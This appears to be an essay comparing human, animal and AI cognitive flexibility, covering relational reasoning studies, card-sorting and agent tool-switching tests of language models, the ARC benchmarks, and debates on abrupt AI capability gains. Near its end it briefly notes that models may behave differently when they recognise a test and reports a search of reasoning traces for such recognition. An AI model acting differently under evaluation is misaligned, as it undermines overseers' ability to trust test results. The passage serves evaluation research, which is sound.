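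Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008) argue in *Darwin's mistake* that Darwin was wrong, because only humans reason about relations between relations. They think this one difference helps to explain human language, science and culture. They accept that the human mind evolved by natural selection, and their claim covers only living species.

### Degree and kind

The journal that published *Darwin's mistake* printed replies from other researchers in the same issue. One of them, the psychologist Gordon Burghardt, objected that "kind" has several meanings and borrowed a list of possibilities from the philosopher Mortimer Adler:

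- Two species have different amounts of the same ability, and other species have every amount in between.
- Two species seem to differ in kind, but only because the species in between are missing.
- A gradual change crosses a threshold and produces a real difference in kind, as cooling turns water into ice.
- One species has something wholly new that no natural process could have produced, such as a soul.

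Burghardt thought that only the last possibility contradicts Darwin, and he classed Penn and colleagues' view as a threshold view. Another psychologist, Thomas Suddendorf, stressed that the gap between humans and their nearest relatives was much narrower only 40,000 years ago, when people shared the planet with Neanderthals and the small-bodied *Homo floresiensis*, both now extinct. Penn and colleagues agreed that if every creature that ever lived were still alive, there would be no significant discontinuity.

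The steps were certainly small. Fossil skulls suggest that the brains of human ancestors roughly tripled in size over about three million years. At 25 years to a generation, that is 120,000 generations, so average brain size increased by about a thousandth of one per cent per generation. It is still disputed whether these small steps added up to a new kind of ability, which would be a qualitative leap that happened gradually.

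*Cognition spaces* (Solé, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) describes the same disagreement about cognition in general. On the continuous view, even single cells sense, learn and correct their own errors in a rudimentary way, and a human mind does more of this with better organisation. On the discontinuous view, cognition requires a specific feature, such as a nervous system or the use of symbols, and anything without it merely behaves adaptively. Supporters of the discontinuous view worry that a looser definition would count almost any responsive system as a mind.

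Solé and colleagues think both views depend on a prior choice about which features matter. They instead place cells, animals, robots and AI systems on a map, with axes such as computational complexity and how much a system interacts with others. The systems form clusters with large empty regions between them. An empty region may reflect an accident of evolution, a physical limit or the habits of engineers, so it doesn't prove that nothing could exist there. The map is too rough to show how far people are from apes.

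### Flexibility without a brain

Simple organisms that cope with situations their ancestors never met support the continuous view. Pezzulo and Levin (2026), in *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence*, define intelligence as reaching a fixed goal by variable means, a definition usually credited to the psychologist William James. One of their examples is the flatworm. Barium, which blocks channels that cells use to control their electrical state, quickly destroys a flatworm's head, but the worm then grows a new head that works in barium. Its cells do this by changing the activity of a handful of genes out of tens of thousands, although nothing in the worm's history had prepared them for barium.

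Newts build the same structure in a different way when their cells are abnormally large. Eight to ten cells normally join to form the wall of a kidney tubule. When researchers make the cells larger, fewer of them form a tubule of the usual size, and when the cells are enormous, a single cell bends around itself to form the same hollow. In another experiment, tadpoles with eyes on their tails learned visual tasks even though the eyes connected to the spinal cord rather than the brain.

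These cases show that some flexibility is much older than brains. They are weaker evidence about human thought, because each organism solves its problem in one narrow domain. A flatworm can't use the way its cells adapted to barium to find food. Someone who holds the discontinuous view can accept all the results as good regulation of the body that isn't yet cognition. The environment may also contribute to the solution. A slime mould can find a short route through a maze, but Solé and colleagues credit this to both the mould and the walls people built around it.

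### Relations between relations

Young children understand that a bird is to its nest as a dog is to its doghouse. The animals look different and so do their homes, so a child has to compare one relation with another. The dispute over whether animals can do this has centred on a test called relational match-to-sample. The animal sees a sample pair of shapes and chooses between two other pairs, one with identical shapes and one with different shapes. The right choice is the identical pair if the sample shapes are identical, and the different pair if they differ. No shape in the right answer appears in the sample, so the animal can't just look for the same shape again.

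In 2001 Joël Fagot and colleagues gave a version of the test to two baboons and two people, using 16 icons in each display instead of two. Both species learned the task and could do it with new icons. When the researchers then cut the sample from 16 icons to two, the people did almost as well as before. The baboons did as well as before when the two icons were the same, but no better than chance when they were different.

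Penn and colleagues think the baboons were comparing amounts of variety. Psychologists can measure variety as entropy, which for a set of all-different icons is the base-2 logarithm of their number. Sixteen different icons have an entropy of 4, two different icons have an entropy of 1, and any number of identical icons has an entropy of 0. Cutting the sample from sixteen icons to two therefore leaves the entropy of a "same" set at 0 but lowers that of a "different" set from 4 to 1, which is much harder to tell from 0. An animal that matched low variety with low variety could have passed the original test without any concept of sameness, and would fail where the baboons failed.

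Two of the replies challenged this explanation. Dedre Gentner and Stella Christie argued that a pair of shapes has no overall texture to compare, so a chimpanzee that passes with pairs must be comparing relations. Four chimpanzees trained to use symbols had passed with pairs, while a fifth without that training had failed. Roger Thompson and Timothy Flemming argued that if sensing variety were enough, rhesus monkeys should pass the matching test, since they can learn to tell identical pairs from different ones. Yet the monkeys still fail it after thousands of trials.

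Penn and colleagues answered that even a pair has an entropy of 0 or 1, and that symbol training may teach chimpanzees to notice the difference. They suggested that the monkeys might lack the sensitivity or processing capacity for the matching test. Their explanation is hard to refute with this test because it fits both the animals that pass and those that fail. Edward Wasserman complained that they had named no test an animal could pass to prove them wrong. Penn and colleagues responded with an appendix of possible experiments, including one in which an animal would have to use a map to find an object.

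Wasserman later helped to analyse a stronger version of the matching test. In *Crows Spontaneously Exhibit Analogical Reasoning*, Smirnova, Zorina and colleagues (2015) trained two hooded crows to match cards by colour, shape or number of items. They then tested the crows on relational trials, in which the right pair matched the sample pair only in how its two items were related. The crows got food whichever pair they chose on these trials, so the reward could not teach them the answer. They chose correctly about 78% of the time in their first sessions. They did get some help from the other trials, which were three times as common. On those, the right pair also matched the sample physically, and only correct choices earned food.

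Kroupin and Carey (2021), in *Population differences in performance on Relational Match to Sample (RMTS)*, conclude from training studies that crows, parrots and several primates have the basic capacity to pass the test. Their most revealing evidence comes from four-year-old children, who normally do no better than chance. Eight practice trials at matching cards by number or size raised the children's scores above chance, although none involved a relation between two shapes on a card. The children must already have had the concepts of same and different but not guessed that the test depended on them. Lampinen similarly attributes the inflexibility of neural networks to a lack of the right practice.

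These results are strong evidence against a simple barrier between people and all other animals on this task. They don't refute Penn and colleagues' narrower claim about analogies in which each item plays a different role. The only evidence that an animal can understand those comes from Sarah, a chimpanzee who reportedly judged that a padlock is to a key as a tin is to a tin opener. Nobody has repeated that result. When researchers retested Sarah on analogies between geometric shapes, they found that she was counting how many features had changed and ignoring which ones.

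### A scaled-up primate brain

*The remarkable, yet not extraordinary, human brain as a scaled-up primate brain* (Herculano-Houzel, 2012) estimates that the human brain has 86 billion neurons, about as many as one would expect in a primate brain of that size. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel counted cells to test whether human brains contain something that other brains lack, as they might if people have a unique mental ability. She helped develop a method that dissolves brain tissue into a uniform liquid, so that researchers can count the cell nuclei in a small sample and multiply to get the total.

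Humans have more neurons than any other primate in the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain that is important for reasoning. According to figures that accompany *No relative expansion of the number of prefrontal neurons* (2016), humans have about 16 billion there, gorillas and orangutans 9 billion, and chimpanzees 6 to 7 billion. The total for the whole brain is a poor guide to ability. In *The elephant brain in numbers*, Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014) counted 257 billion neurons in an African elephant's brain, three times as many as in a human brain. But 251 billion were in the cerebellum, which helps to control movement, and only about 6 billion were in the rest of the brain.

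The counts suggest that evolution produced the human brain by extending an existing design. This lends some support to the view that AI will advance by scaling up current methods. It is also consistent with a threshold, since extending the same design could produce an abrupt change in ability at some point.

The number of neurons can't be the whole explanation. *The uniqueness of the human brain*, a review, reports that some people have at least twice as many cortical neurons as others. That ratio is nearly as large as the one between the average human and the average chimpanzee, yet no healthy adult is limited to what a chimpanzee can do. A count also leaves out how the neurons connect, so two brains with the same number could work very differently.

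Penn and colleagues expected the important differences to be in connections and timing, especially in the prefrontal cortex, the part behind the forehead. Their computer model of relational reasoning, LISA, needed an extra system to track which item plays which role. Because this system was hard to build into a neural network, they doubted that evolution could have produced it just by making brains bigger. Later research found that people do not have an unusually large share of their neurons in the prefrontal cortex, which rules out the simplest version of their idea but not a difference in wiring. The argument from difficulty is weaker now that language models have learned to solve many analogies without a hand-built system of this kind, though early models did badly when Mitchell and Lewis changed the alphabet used in the problems.

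### What children get from other people

A single human mind may be closer to an ape's than human achievements suggest. Michael Tomasello and Hannes Rakoczy imagined a child who survives alone on a desert island until adulthood. They say, in a passage that Penn and colleagues quote, that the child's cognitive skills would differ from those of other great apes "perhaps a little, but not very much". On this account, the ability to share goals and intentions sets people apart. It lets each generation learn what the last one knew and add to it.

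In 2007 Esther Herrmann, Tomasello and others tested the idea by giving the same problems to chimpanzees, orangutans and two-and-a-half-year-old children. The children and the chimpanzees did about equally well on problems about space, quantities and causes. The children did much better on social problems, such as copying a solution or understanding what someone was trying to do. We would expect this pattern if children start with a talent for learning from others and acquire much of the rest later.

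Allen Gardner, who had raised chimpanzees in a human home, objected in his reply to Penn and colleagues that the study's testers were in full view and could have given hints without meaning to, as Clever Hans's questioners did. Hints alone don't easily explain why the children were ahead only on the social problems. His other objection, which is harder to answer, is that psychologists usually compare children from ordinary homes with caged chimpanzees, and that a child raised in a cage would probably do badly too.

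Other evidence suggests that culture changes how people think as well as how much they know. Gentner and Christie describe a study of how people and apes remember where an object is. Someone can remember that a cup is on their left or that it is at the north end of the table, and only the second description still works after they turn round. Four species of great ape relied on the surroundings, as did German four-year-olds. By the age of eight, Dutch children relied on their own left and right, while Namibian children whose language uses compass-like directions relied on the landscape. Gentner and Christie also found that deaf children in Turkey who grew up without a conventional language did substantially worse than hearing children on a task that required comparing spatial arrangements.

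Culture can't fully explain human intelligence either. Gardner's chimpanzees learned signs in much the way children do, but more slowly, and no chimpanzee raised by people has learned algebra. Children must already have some ability that lets them absorb so much from their culture. Gentner and Christie accept this, and think people are born with a potential for relational thought that language and culture develop.

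Culture may also explain why language models became useful while they were still much less flexible than people. Their training data includes a large part of what people have written down, so they start with the culture that the child on the island never gets. This also means that they can't repeat the human rise simply by gaining access to that culture. Further gains from culture would have to come from adding to it, or from AI systems passing on what they learn to one another.

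### From chimpanzees to AI

Yudkowsky uses human evolution as a precedent for a sudden rise in AI's power. Chimpanzee and human brains have the same main parts, and their lineages separated several million years ago, which is recent by evolutionary standards. Yet people have landed on the Moon, while chimpanzees use sticks to fish for termites. He infers that a modest improvement in a mind can enormously increase what it can do. A similar improvement in AI could increase its power just as steeply, and could happen sooner because developers work much faster than evolution.

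Christiano accepts that the human rise was abrupt but thinks it had a special cause. Evolution was selecting chimpanzees and their ancestors for success at living as apes. A talent for science would have done little for an ape, so easy improvements in that talent could go unused for millions of years. Similarly, a dog breeder who has only ever selected for coat colour will make quick progress in the first few generations after switching to speed, while someone who has bred racing dogs for a century will have to work for each small gain. AI developers are more like the second breeder, because they have been selecting for usefulness all along.

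Yudkowsky's argument requires that the change in brains was modest and that it caused most of the change in power. Neuron counts offer some support for the first claim, but the timing is harder to reconcile with the second. *Homo sapiens* has existed for roughly 300,000 years and began farming only about 12,000 years ago, so most of the increase in power came long after the increase in brain size. He can reply that no other species could have built up such a culture, and that the change in brains was therefore decisive even if its effects took a long time to appear. But in that case, the human precedent is a new mental ability that had little visible effect for thousands of generations. AI could show the effects sooner, because writing already exists.

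Christiano's reply holds only if technological skill was of little use to human ancestors until late. But the oldest stone tools are around three million years old, so toolmaking was probably useful throughout the period in which brains tripled in size. He could answer that evolution selected for making slightly better stone tools and could not have selected for doing physics. The tools also improved very slowly for most of that time, which fits his expectation of slow gains where selection is already acting.

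Christiano's argument also assumes that developers select for the abilities that matter, which is only partly true. Arithmetic and translation, for example, emerged as by-products of training language models to predict text, much as humans became able to land on the Moon without evolution selecting for that ability. Unlike evolution, however, developers test each new model on a wide range of tasks and quickly start training for whatever customers want. If he is right, abrupt changes are most likely in abilities that developers neither test for nor expect to sell.

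### What the human case can tell us about machines

If human intelligence arose gradually, then at least one path leads from simple creatures to people through small changes, and every creature along it was able to survive. That would be evidence against the idea that general intelligence needs a sudden redesign, but it would not show that current AI methods are on such a path or that AI will advance slowly. Human brains grew by a thousandth of one per cent per generation, yet people changed the planet within a few centuries of modern science.

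An abrupt origin would show that a threshold existed on the path our ancestors took, but AI is developing its abilities in a very different order. Human ancestors could see, climb and find food for millions of years before anyone could prove a theorem, while AI systems have proved famous theorems and still can't reliably clear a dinner table in an unfamiliar home. If the human threshold depended on adding language to existing perceptual and physical skills, it might not exist for a system that began with language, or it could come at a different point.

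Human evolution is also a single case. Even if general intelligence almost never evolves, anyone who asks how it arose will belong to a species in which it did. The human record can therefore show that general intelligence can evolve, but it is a poor guide to how easily another process would produce it.

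## How cognitive flexibility is measured in people and in AI

Flexible thinking is much easier to study in living people than in their ancestors, because a psychologist can change the rules of a task and watch how people respond. In 2025 and 2026, several research groups gave such tasks to language models. The best models did as well as people on the standard tests, but results were more mixed on longer and less tidy tasks.

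### Sorting cards when the rule changes

The best-known method, the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, dates from the 1940s. The player has to match each new card to one of four cards, which show one red triangle, two green stars, three yellow crosses and four blue circles. A new card with two yellow triangles matches the crosses by colour, the stars by number and the red triangle by shape. The examiner says only "right" or "wrong", so the player has to work out the rule. After a run of correct answers, often ten, the examiner changes the rule without warning.

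A flexible player soon drops a rule that has stopped working and tries another. Psychologists call clinging to the old rule perseveration, and they count the errors it causes. They also count the times a player abandons a rule that still works, because someone who changed rules after every card would never perseverate but would do very badly.

Researchers count perseveration in different ways. Suppose the rule has just changed from colour to shape, and the next five cards go like this:

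| Card | Player sorts by | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Colour | Wrong |
| 2 | Colour | Wrong |
| 3 | Number | Wrong |
| 4 | Colour | Wrong |
| 5 | Shape | Right |

*Visual Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Level Cognitive Flexibility* (Hao, Alexandre and Yu, 2025) counts every wrong use of the old rule, which gives three errors, including card 1, when nobody could have known that the rule had changed. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) counts an error when a player repeats the wrong category after negative feedback, which happens once, on card 2. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) counts any return to a rule that feedback has already ruled out, which would give two errors, on cards 2 and 4. A perfect player can score zero on the last two counts but not on the first, so error figures from different studies are not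 directly comparable.

### The cost of switching tasks

In a task-switching experiment, the participant always knows the rule. A person might see a series of digits on coloured backgrounds. When the background is blue, they say whether the digit is odd or even, and when it is yellow, they say whether the digit is above or below five. Researchers compare answers just after a switch with answers when the task stays the same. If someone takes 600 milliseconds on a repeated task and 750 after a switch, the switch cost is 150 milliseconds. Researchers calculate a switch cost for errors the same way. Time to prepare usually reduces the switch cost but doesn't eliminate it.

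The subtraction matters because it separates flexibility from general ability. A slow person and a fast one can have the same switch cost.

Response time is a poor measure of flexibility in AI because it also depends on the chips and the network. Researchers can use accuracy instead. Haznitrama and colleagues, for example, filled a conversation with film reviews and then asked a question about abstract algebra. On a set of such switches, Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.962 and GLM-4.5V scored 0.635. But they report no scores for the same questions without a switch, so GLM-4.5V may have had trouble switching or may just be worse at algebra.

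### Language models at the card table

Hao and colleagues gave a 64-card version of the sorting test to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and to 30 people aged 20 to 35. The models saw the cards either as pictures or as written descriptions. They had to answer at once in some runs and reason step by step in others.

The models did much better when they reasoned before answering. With written descriptions, Claude completed an average of 0.5 runs of ten correct answers when it had to answer at once, and 5.0 when it reasoned first. The other two models rose from 0.3 or 0.4 to more than 4.5. People averaged 4.7. So Claude, with the same connections, could look much less flexible than a person or slightly more flexible, depending on whether it reasoned first.

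*Strong Memory, Weak Control* (2025) tested language models on five psychological tasks. It argues that letting the models reason step by step makes the comparison with people unfair, because the tasks measure automatic rather than deliberate thought. This objection is good for task switching, where people answer in under a second, but weaker for card sorting, where people also stop and think about what the rule might be.

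The card test could have been in the models' training data. To check whether the models had just memorised the usual cards, Hao and colleagues disguised the test as a task about alien star systems, with orbits, atmospheres and moons in place of shapes, colours and numbers. The models did about as well as before, so they had not. The best strategy in both versions is to keep a rule while it works and drop it when it fails. The models may still have learned this in training, because any good description of the test would include it.

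Small changes to the instructions also affected performance. When Hao and colleagues removed a sentence saying that the rule never combines two features, Gemini's average fell from 4.8 completed runs to 2.6, while Claude's fell only from 5.0 to 4.7.

Haznitrama and colleagues tested ten newer models and 11 people. Players needed only five correct answers in a row for each rule, and their score for that rule was five divided by the number of cards they took. Someone who made one error per rule would score 5/6, or 0.83. In this comparison, both the people and the models could see their earlier moves. The table shows average scores on the easier version and how often each model went back to a rule that feedback had shown to be wrong.

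| Player | Score, text | Score, pictures | Returns to a ruled-out rule, text | Returns, pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.86 | 0.86 | not reported | not reported |
| GPT-5 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0% | 1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.3% | 0% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0% | 32% |
| o4-mini | 0.79 | 0.35 | 1% | 9% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 0.23 | 0.42 | 73% | 62% |

People and the best models score so close to the practical maximum that the test can't show which of them is more flexible. A lower score doesn't necessarily mean that a player is inflexible. Grok never went back to a ruled-out rule with written cards, but it did so about a third of the time with pictures. Misreading the pictures is a more likely explanation than inflexibility, since a player who misreads the cards will draw the wrong conclusion from the feedback and make errors that look just like perseveration.

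### More flexible than people, and less like them

GPT-5 never returned to a ruled-out rule in the text version, even when Haznitrama and colleagues added a fourth feature to the cards. Healthy adults sometimes keep using an old rule. Those in Hao's study averaged 6.9 perseverative errors, and only about 4.7 of those were the unavoidable errors at a change of rule. A model that never keeps using an old rule is more flexible than people but less like them, so a researcher who used the human error rate as the target would have to give GPT-5 a lower score for avoiding these errors.

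The number and pattern of errors therefore need separate scores. In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared five models with 120 people, mostly students, over 64 rounds of card sorting. Four models got more cards right than people did, and the fifth, DeepSeek-R1, did about as well. People made mostly non-perseverative errors, while the four better models made mostly perseverative ones.

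The models' pattern was unlike that of Li's students, but it is better evidence of good play than of clinging to the old rule, because a perfect player would show much the same pattern. Such a player makes one unavoidable error when the rule changes, then has to guess between the two other rules. That guess is wrong half the time, which adds half an error on average. If the unavoidable error counts as perseverative, as it seems to in Li's definition, about two-thirds of a perfect player's errors after a change are perseverative.

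It's also unclear which error pattern is the human one. Hao's participants made more perseverative errors than other errors (6.9 versus 2.8), while Li and colleagues found the reverse. The two studies used different instructions and different people, and either could explain the difference. A claim that a model makes "human-like" errors on this test therefore needs to specify the group of people it is being compared with.

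Li and colleagues also compared players by fitting a simple mathematical model to their choices. The model divides a player's attention among colour, shape and number. When sorting by colour turns out to be wrong, colour's share is multiplied by (1 − *p*), where *p* is the player's sensitivity to negative feedback. A share of 80% drops to 60% if *p* is 0.25, and to zero if *p* is 1. All five language models had a higher *p* than people, so they shifted their attention more sharply after a mistake.

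Researchers can also measure likeness by comparing which versions of a test people and models do worse on. Haznitrama and colleagues ranked ten versions of two tests, card sorting and a box-searching memory game, by how well each person and model did. A correlation of 1 would mean that two rankings were identical. The correlation was 0.79 for a typical pair of people, 0.79 between Gemini 3 Pro and people, and 0.72 between GPT-5 and people. For the other eight models, the correlation with people was near zero or negative.

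Two of the most capable models here were also the most human-like, which is mild evidence against the view that ability and human-likeness will diverge. The evidence is only mild because ten versions is a small sample, and because many of the weaker models failed wherever they had to read a picture. Better image reading alone could have made their rankings more human-like.

### Flexibility as one part of a profile

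Card sorting tests cognitive flexibility, which is one of many abilities in Google DeepMind's framework. The full version, which Burnell, Kelly and their colleagues published in March 2026, divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking) and executive functions. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. Cognitive flexibility belongs to the executive functions, along with planning, setting goals, suppressing habits, resolving conflicts and working memory.

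Under the framework, researchers first test an AI system on a wide range of tasks for each faculty. Developers should never have seen these tasks, and an independent group should check both the tasks and the results. Researchers then give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a representative sample of adults who have completed at least secondary school. Finally, they calculate what percentage of those people the system outperforms on each faculty, which gives a profile of ten percentiles rather than one total.

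DeepMind's published profiles are of imaginary systems, so they provide no evidence yet about real ones. The design is much better than a comparison with 11 or 30 volunteers, but it could still hide inflexibility. If a system beat 90% of people on five of the six executive functions and only 10% on flexibility, averaging the six would put it at the 77th percentile. A percentile also measures only how well a system performs, so two systems could both beat half the sample while making entirely different mistakes.

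*A Definition of AGI*, which gave GPT-4 27% and GPT-5 57%, turns a similar list of abilities into a total. It takes its list from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists built up from a century of data on how people's scores on different mental tests go together. Reasoning about new problems is worth ten of the hundred points, and flexibility is a small part of that:

| Part of reasoning | Points available | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
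|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Induction | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Understanding other minds | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Planning | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Adaptation | 1 | 0 | 0 |

"Adaptation" means working out an unstated rule from feedback, as in the Wisconsin test. It counts for only one point in a hundred, so a model with no flexibility of this kind could still score 99%. Anyone who considers flexibility central to general intelligence will think that weight is far too low.

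GPT-5's zero is also hard to reconcile with its results on the card test, where it completed every rule in every version that Haznitrama and colleagues gave it. The settings may explain the difference. *A Definition of AGI* tested GPT-5 in "Auto" mode, in which the system decides how much to reason, while Haznitrama and colleagues kept reasoning switched on throughout. Hao's models did badly without reasoning, so the difference in settings could be enough to explain the zero. It is safer to treat the zero as a result for one setting than as proof that GPT-5 lacked the ability.

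### When the task is longer

Card sorting is short and simple, and the player gets clear feedback after every move. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) applies the idea to a task closer to office work. An AI agent had to schedule meetings using three groups of tools that all did the same job. Only one group worked at a time, and Ye changed which one without telling the agent. A tool that didn't work returned a failure message.

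After 40 turns, Ye split each run into copies with an identical history. In one copy the same group kept working, and in another a group that had never worked before took over. Comparing these copies makes it possible to measure a switch cost. The table shows the percentage of the next 25 turns in which each model completed its task, averaged over 16 runs.

| Model | Working group unchanged | New working group | Cost in points |
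|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 87% | 11 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 94% | 66% | 28 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 100% | 60% | 40 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 80% | 39% | 41 |

GPT-5.5, the most capable of the four, had by far the lowest switching cost, but it didn't switch much. After the change, it sent only a quarter of its calls to the group that worked, and in about half of its turns it called all three groups. Calling all three reaches the working group even if the model hasn't noticed that the other two don't work. This can be a sensible policy when extra calls use few resources, but it isn't the ability that the card test measures.

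Ye then told the models to reuse whichever tool had worked most recently and to change groups after a failure. Ye scored each model by multiplying together the shares of calls that went to the working group after each change. GPT-5.5's score rose from 0.14 to 0.86 and DeepSeek's from 0.38 to 0.74, while the other two hardly improved. So GPT-5.5 could switch cleanly but did not do so by default, which counts against the idea that it lacked an essential mechanism for switching. However, the instruction told the models the strategy that a flexible player is supposed to find. Ye's main results include no human baseline, so they don't show how well an office worker would have done.

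Other long tasks require lessons to carry over from one attempt to the next. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, built a test called EBR-bench in which models repeatedly play a complex board game, Earthborne Rangers. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in July, two months before GPT-6 Astra, that there was little evidence so far of models learning from experience. This fits the complaint that models stop learning once their makers release them. This failing differs from perseveration, because a player can drop a bad rule within one game and still start the next without having learned from it.

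Many longer tasks also lack the clear feedback of card sorting, where players are told each time they make a mistake. A researcher with a mediocre first draft has to notice that it is mediocre, without being told, before trying something else. A model that overrated its own work could fail to notice and stick with its first attempt. The card tests may therefore measure only the easier part of flexibility, which is changing course after being told that something is wrong.

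### A test of the four positions

Judging whether AI progress is gradual requires giving the same test to many generations of models, and the card studies provide little of this data. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro both scored close to the maximum. On the easier text version, GLM-4.6V scored 0.30, much lower than the 0.77 of its predecessor, GLM-4.5V.

A better test would use private tasks that are harder than card sorting and would change the rule in three ways. The new rule might be one the player has used before, one that the instructions mention but the player hasn't yet needed, or one of a kind that the instructions never mention, such as matching whatever feature the previous card did not share. Each task with a rule change would be compared with a version without one, as in Ye's study, and a large sample of adults would do the same tasks.

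If intelligence advances gradually, the performance lost to all three kinds of change should shrink from one generation of AI to the next as training becomes broader, though at different speeds. If several generations made no progress on the unmentioned rules, even with partial credit for getting closer, that would be evidence against the gradual view.

People who think something essential is missing should expect models to become excellent at the first two kinds of change while the third stays about as hard as ever, until someone builds a system with the missing part. They would have to name that part beforehand.

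To test the threshold view, researchers would also have to measure separately the skills the task requires: reading the card, keeping track of the feedback, thinking of possible rules and giving up the old rule. The view predicts that as these skills improve steadily, results on the whole task will stay poor for a long time and then climb steeply. It would look wrong if models did well on the whole task while one of the skills was still weak.

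People who reject human-likeness as a measure of AI can accept any of these results about how well models perform. But they predict that the pattern of models' errors won't reliably become more human as performance improves. They would have to reconsider if the close match between people and the two best models in Haznitrama's study persisted on harder tasks and with later models.

For the comparison to be fair, researchers would need to give every model the same reasoning allowance or report results for several, because newer models often reason for longer. They would also have to keep the wording and the harness fixed, and use text as well as pictures so that trouble reading images isn't mistaken for rigidity. They should penalise each guess, or a model could do well by trying everything at once. A model might also behave differently if it recognised the test. Ye searched the reasoning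 of two models for signs that they had recognised it, and found explicit mentions in none of 35,095 passages for DeepSeek and 37 of 44,240 for MiMo.

Training is the hardest problem to control for. Haznitrama and colleagues note that a computer can generate their tasks in large numbers, and suggest using them to train models. If developers do so, scores on card sorting will rise, but this will show only that practice at card sorting works. Lampinen, who blames inflexibility on a lack of practice, could fairly call the improvement real progress if it extended to kinds of change the models had never practised. To find out, researchers would have to keep the third kind of rule secret, invent a new one for each generation of models, and use people's results to check that the new rules were no easier than the old.

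## The ARC puzzles and games: flexibility scores from 2019 to 2026

ARC Prize already tests flexibility in roughly this way. It bases its official scores on secret tasks, tries out its tasks on members of the public, and introduces a new kind of task when AI masters the old one. The original test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, is a set of puzzles that François Chollet published in 2019. ARC Prize, which he co-founded, added harder puzzles in 2025 (ARC-AGI-2) and games in 2026 (ARC-AGI-3). Language models started at or near zero on all three tests, and by November 2026 the best score on each was above 95%.

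### Intelligence as efficiency

Chollet published the puzzles alongside a paper, *On the Measure of Intelligence*, which defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. He didn't want to measure skill itself because developers can buy it. With enough practice games or enough hand-written rules, a program can play superb chess and still be unable to do anything else. In simplified form, his formula is:

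intelligence = average over many tasks of (skill reached × difficulty of generalising) ÷ (priors + experience)

The difficulty of generalising is how far a task lies from anything the learner has met before. Priors are the knowledge a learner starts with, and experience is the practice it gets. Suppose two systems reach the same skill at an equally unfamiliar game, the first with 10 units of priors and experience and the second with 1,000. By the formula, the first is 100 times as intelligent on that game. Nobody can calculate exact values for a real system because, as with Legg and Hutter's formula, that would require finding the shortest program for a job.

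The ARC tests are a practical substitute for Chollet's formula. Their tasks rely only on ideas that almost everyone has, such as that objects persist and that shapes can be symmetrical, and solvers get little practice. But the scores leave out whatever a model learned before the test, which the formula would count. For example, ARC Prize (2025) describes CompressARC, an entry in the 2025 competition, as a network of 76,000 connections with no earlier training, which learns each puzzle from that puzzle alone. It solved 20% of a set of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. By the formula, it might still score higher than a language model that solved 75% after training on much of the internet.

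Chollet argues that pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict text, can't produce this kind of efficiency by itself. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), he compares a language model to a store of millions of small programs. A prompt retrieves one, and the model applies it. More pretraining adds more programs, which helps with familiar tasks. A new kind of task needs a program that isn't in the store, so the model has to assemble one from existing parts when the task arrives. Chollet thought models that answered at once couldn't do this, however large they were.

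### The puzzles

An ARC puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, each with a "before" and an "after". In one puzzle from the public training set, the "before" grids have green lines on a black background. In the "after" grids, every black area that the lines enclose has turned yellow. The solver then gets a new "before" grid and has to produce the whole "after" grid without a mistake. The solver isn't told the rule, and each puzzle has a different one, so remembering old answers doesn't help much. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people take about 30 seconds on average to solve an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and about five minutes to solve an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, which may require several rules in sequence.

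| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | GPT-3 | 0% | |
| 2024 | GPT-4o | 5% | |
| December 2024 | o3, test version | 75.7% | |
| May 2025 | o3 | | 3% |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | | 37.6% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | over 90% | over 90% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 98.5% | 95.8% |

*ARC-AGI-2*, a 2025 paper by Chollet and colleagues, reports o3's score on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark. The test version of o3 reached 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1 with 172 times as much computing.

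The years before o3 are the strongest evidence in the ARC record for the missing-ingredient view. In a 2020 competition, a program that tried combinations of hand-written operations solved about 20% of the puzzles. Language models became far larger and more capable between 2020 and 2024 but gained only five points. OpenAI then trained models to reason at length before answering, and the score rose by 70 points. Chollet guessed that o3 searched through many chains of reasoning for one that suited the puzzle, which would amount to assembling a new program. He concluded that no amount of computing would have got GPT-4 to the same result.

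Gradualists can point out that o1, an earlier reasoning model, had scored between GPT-4o and o3, so a slightly worse version did come first. Christiano expects smooth progress only where developers compete, and AI companies had little reason to compete on ARC before 2025, when the four leading ones began to publish their scores. Some of the rise may also have come from training on ARC puzzles, since OpenAI had trained o3 on 75% of the public training set. ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training.

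Even if these replies hold, Chollet was right that more pretraining would not have been enough. *ARC-AGI-3* notes that even in March 2026 the latest models still did poorly on the 2019 puzzles when they had only pretraining. But AI companies were able to add what was missing to language models within a few years, and it is now part of the "present methods" that critics mean when they say something is still missing.

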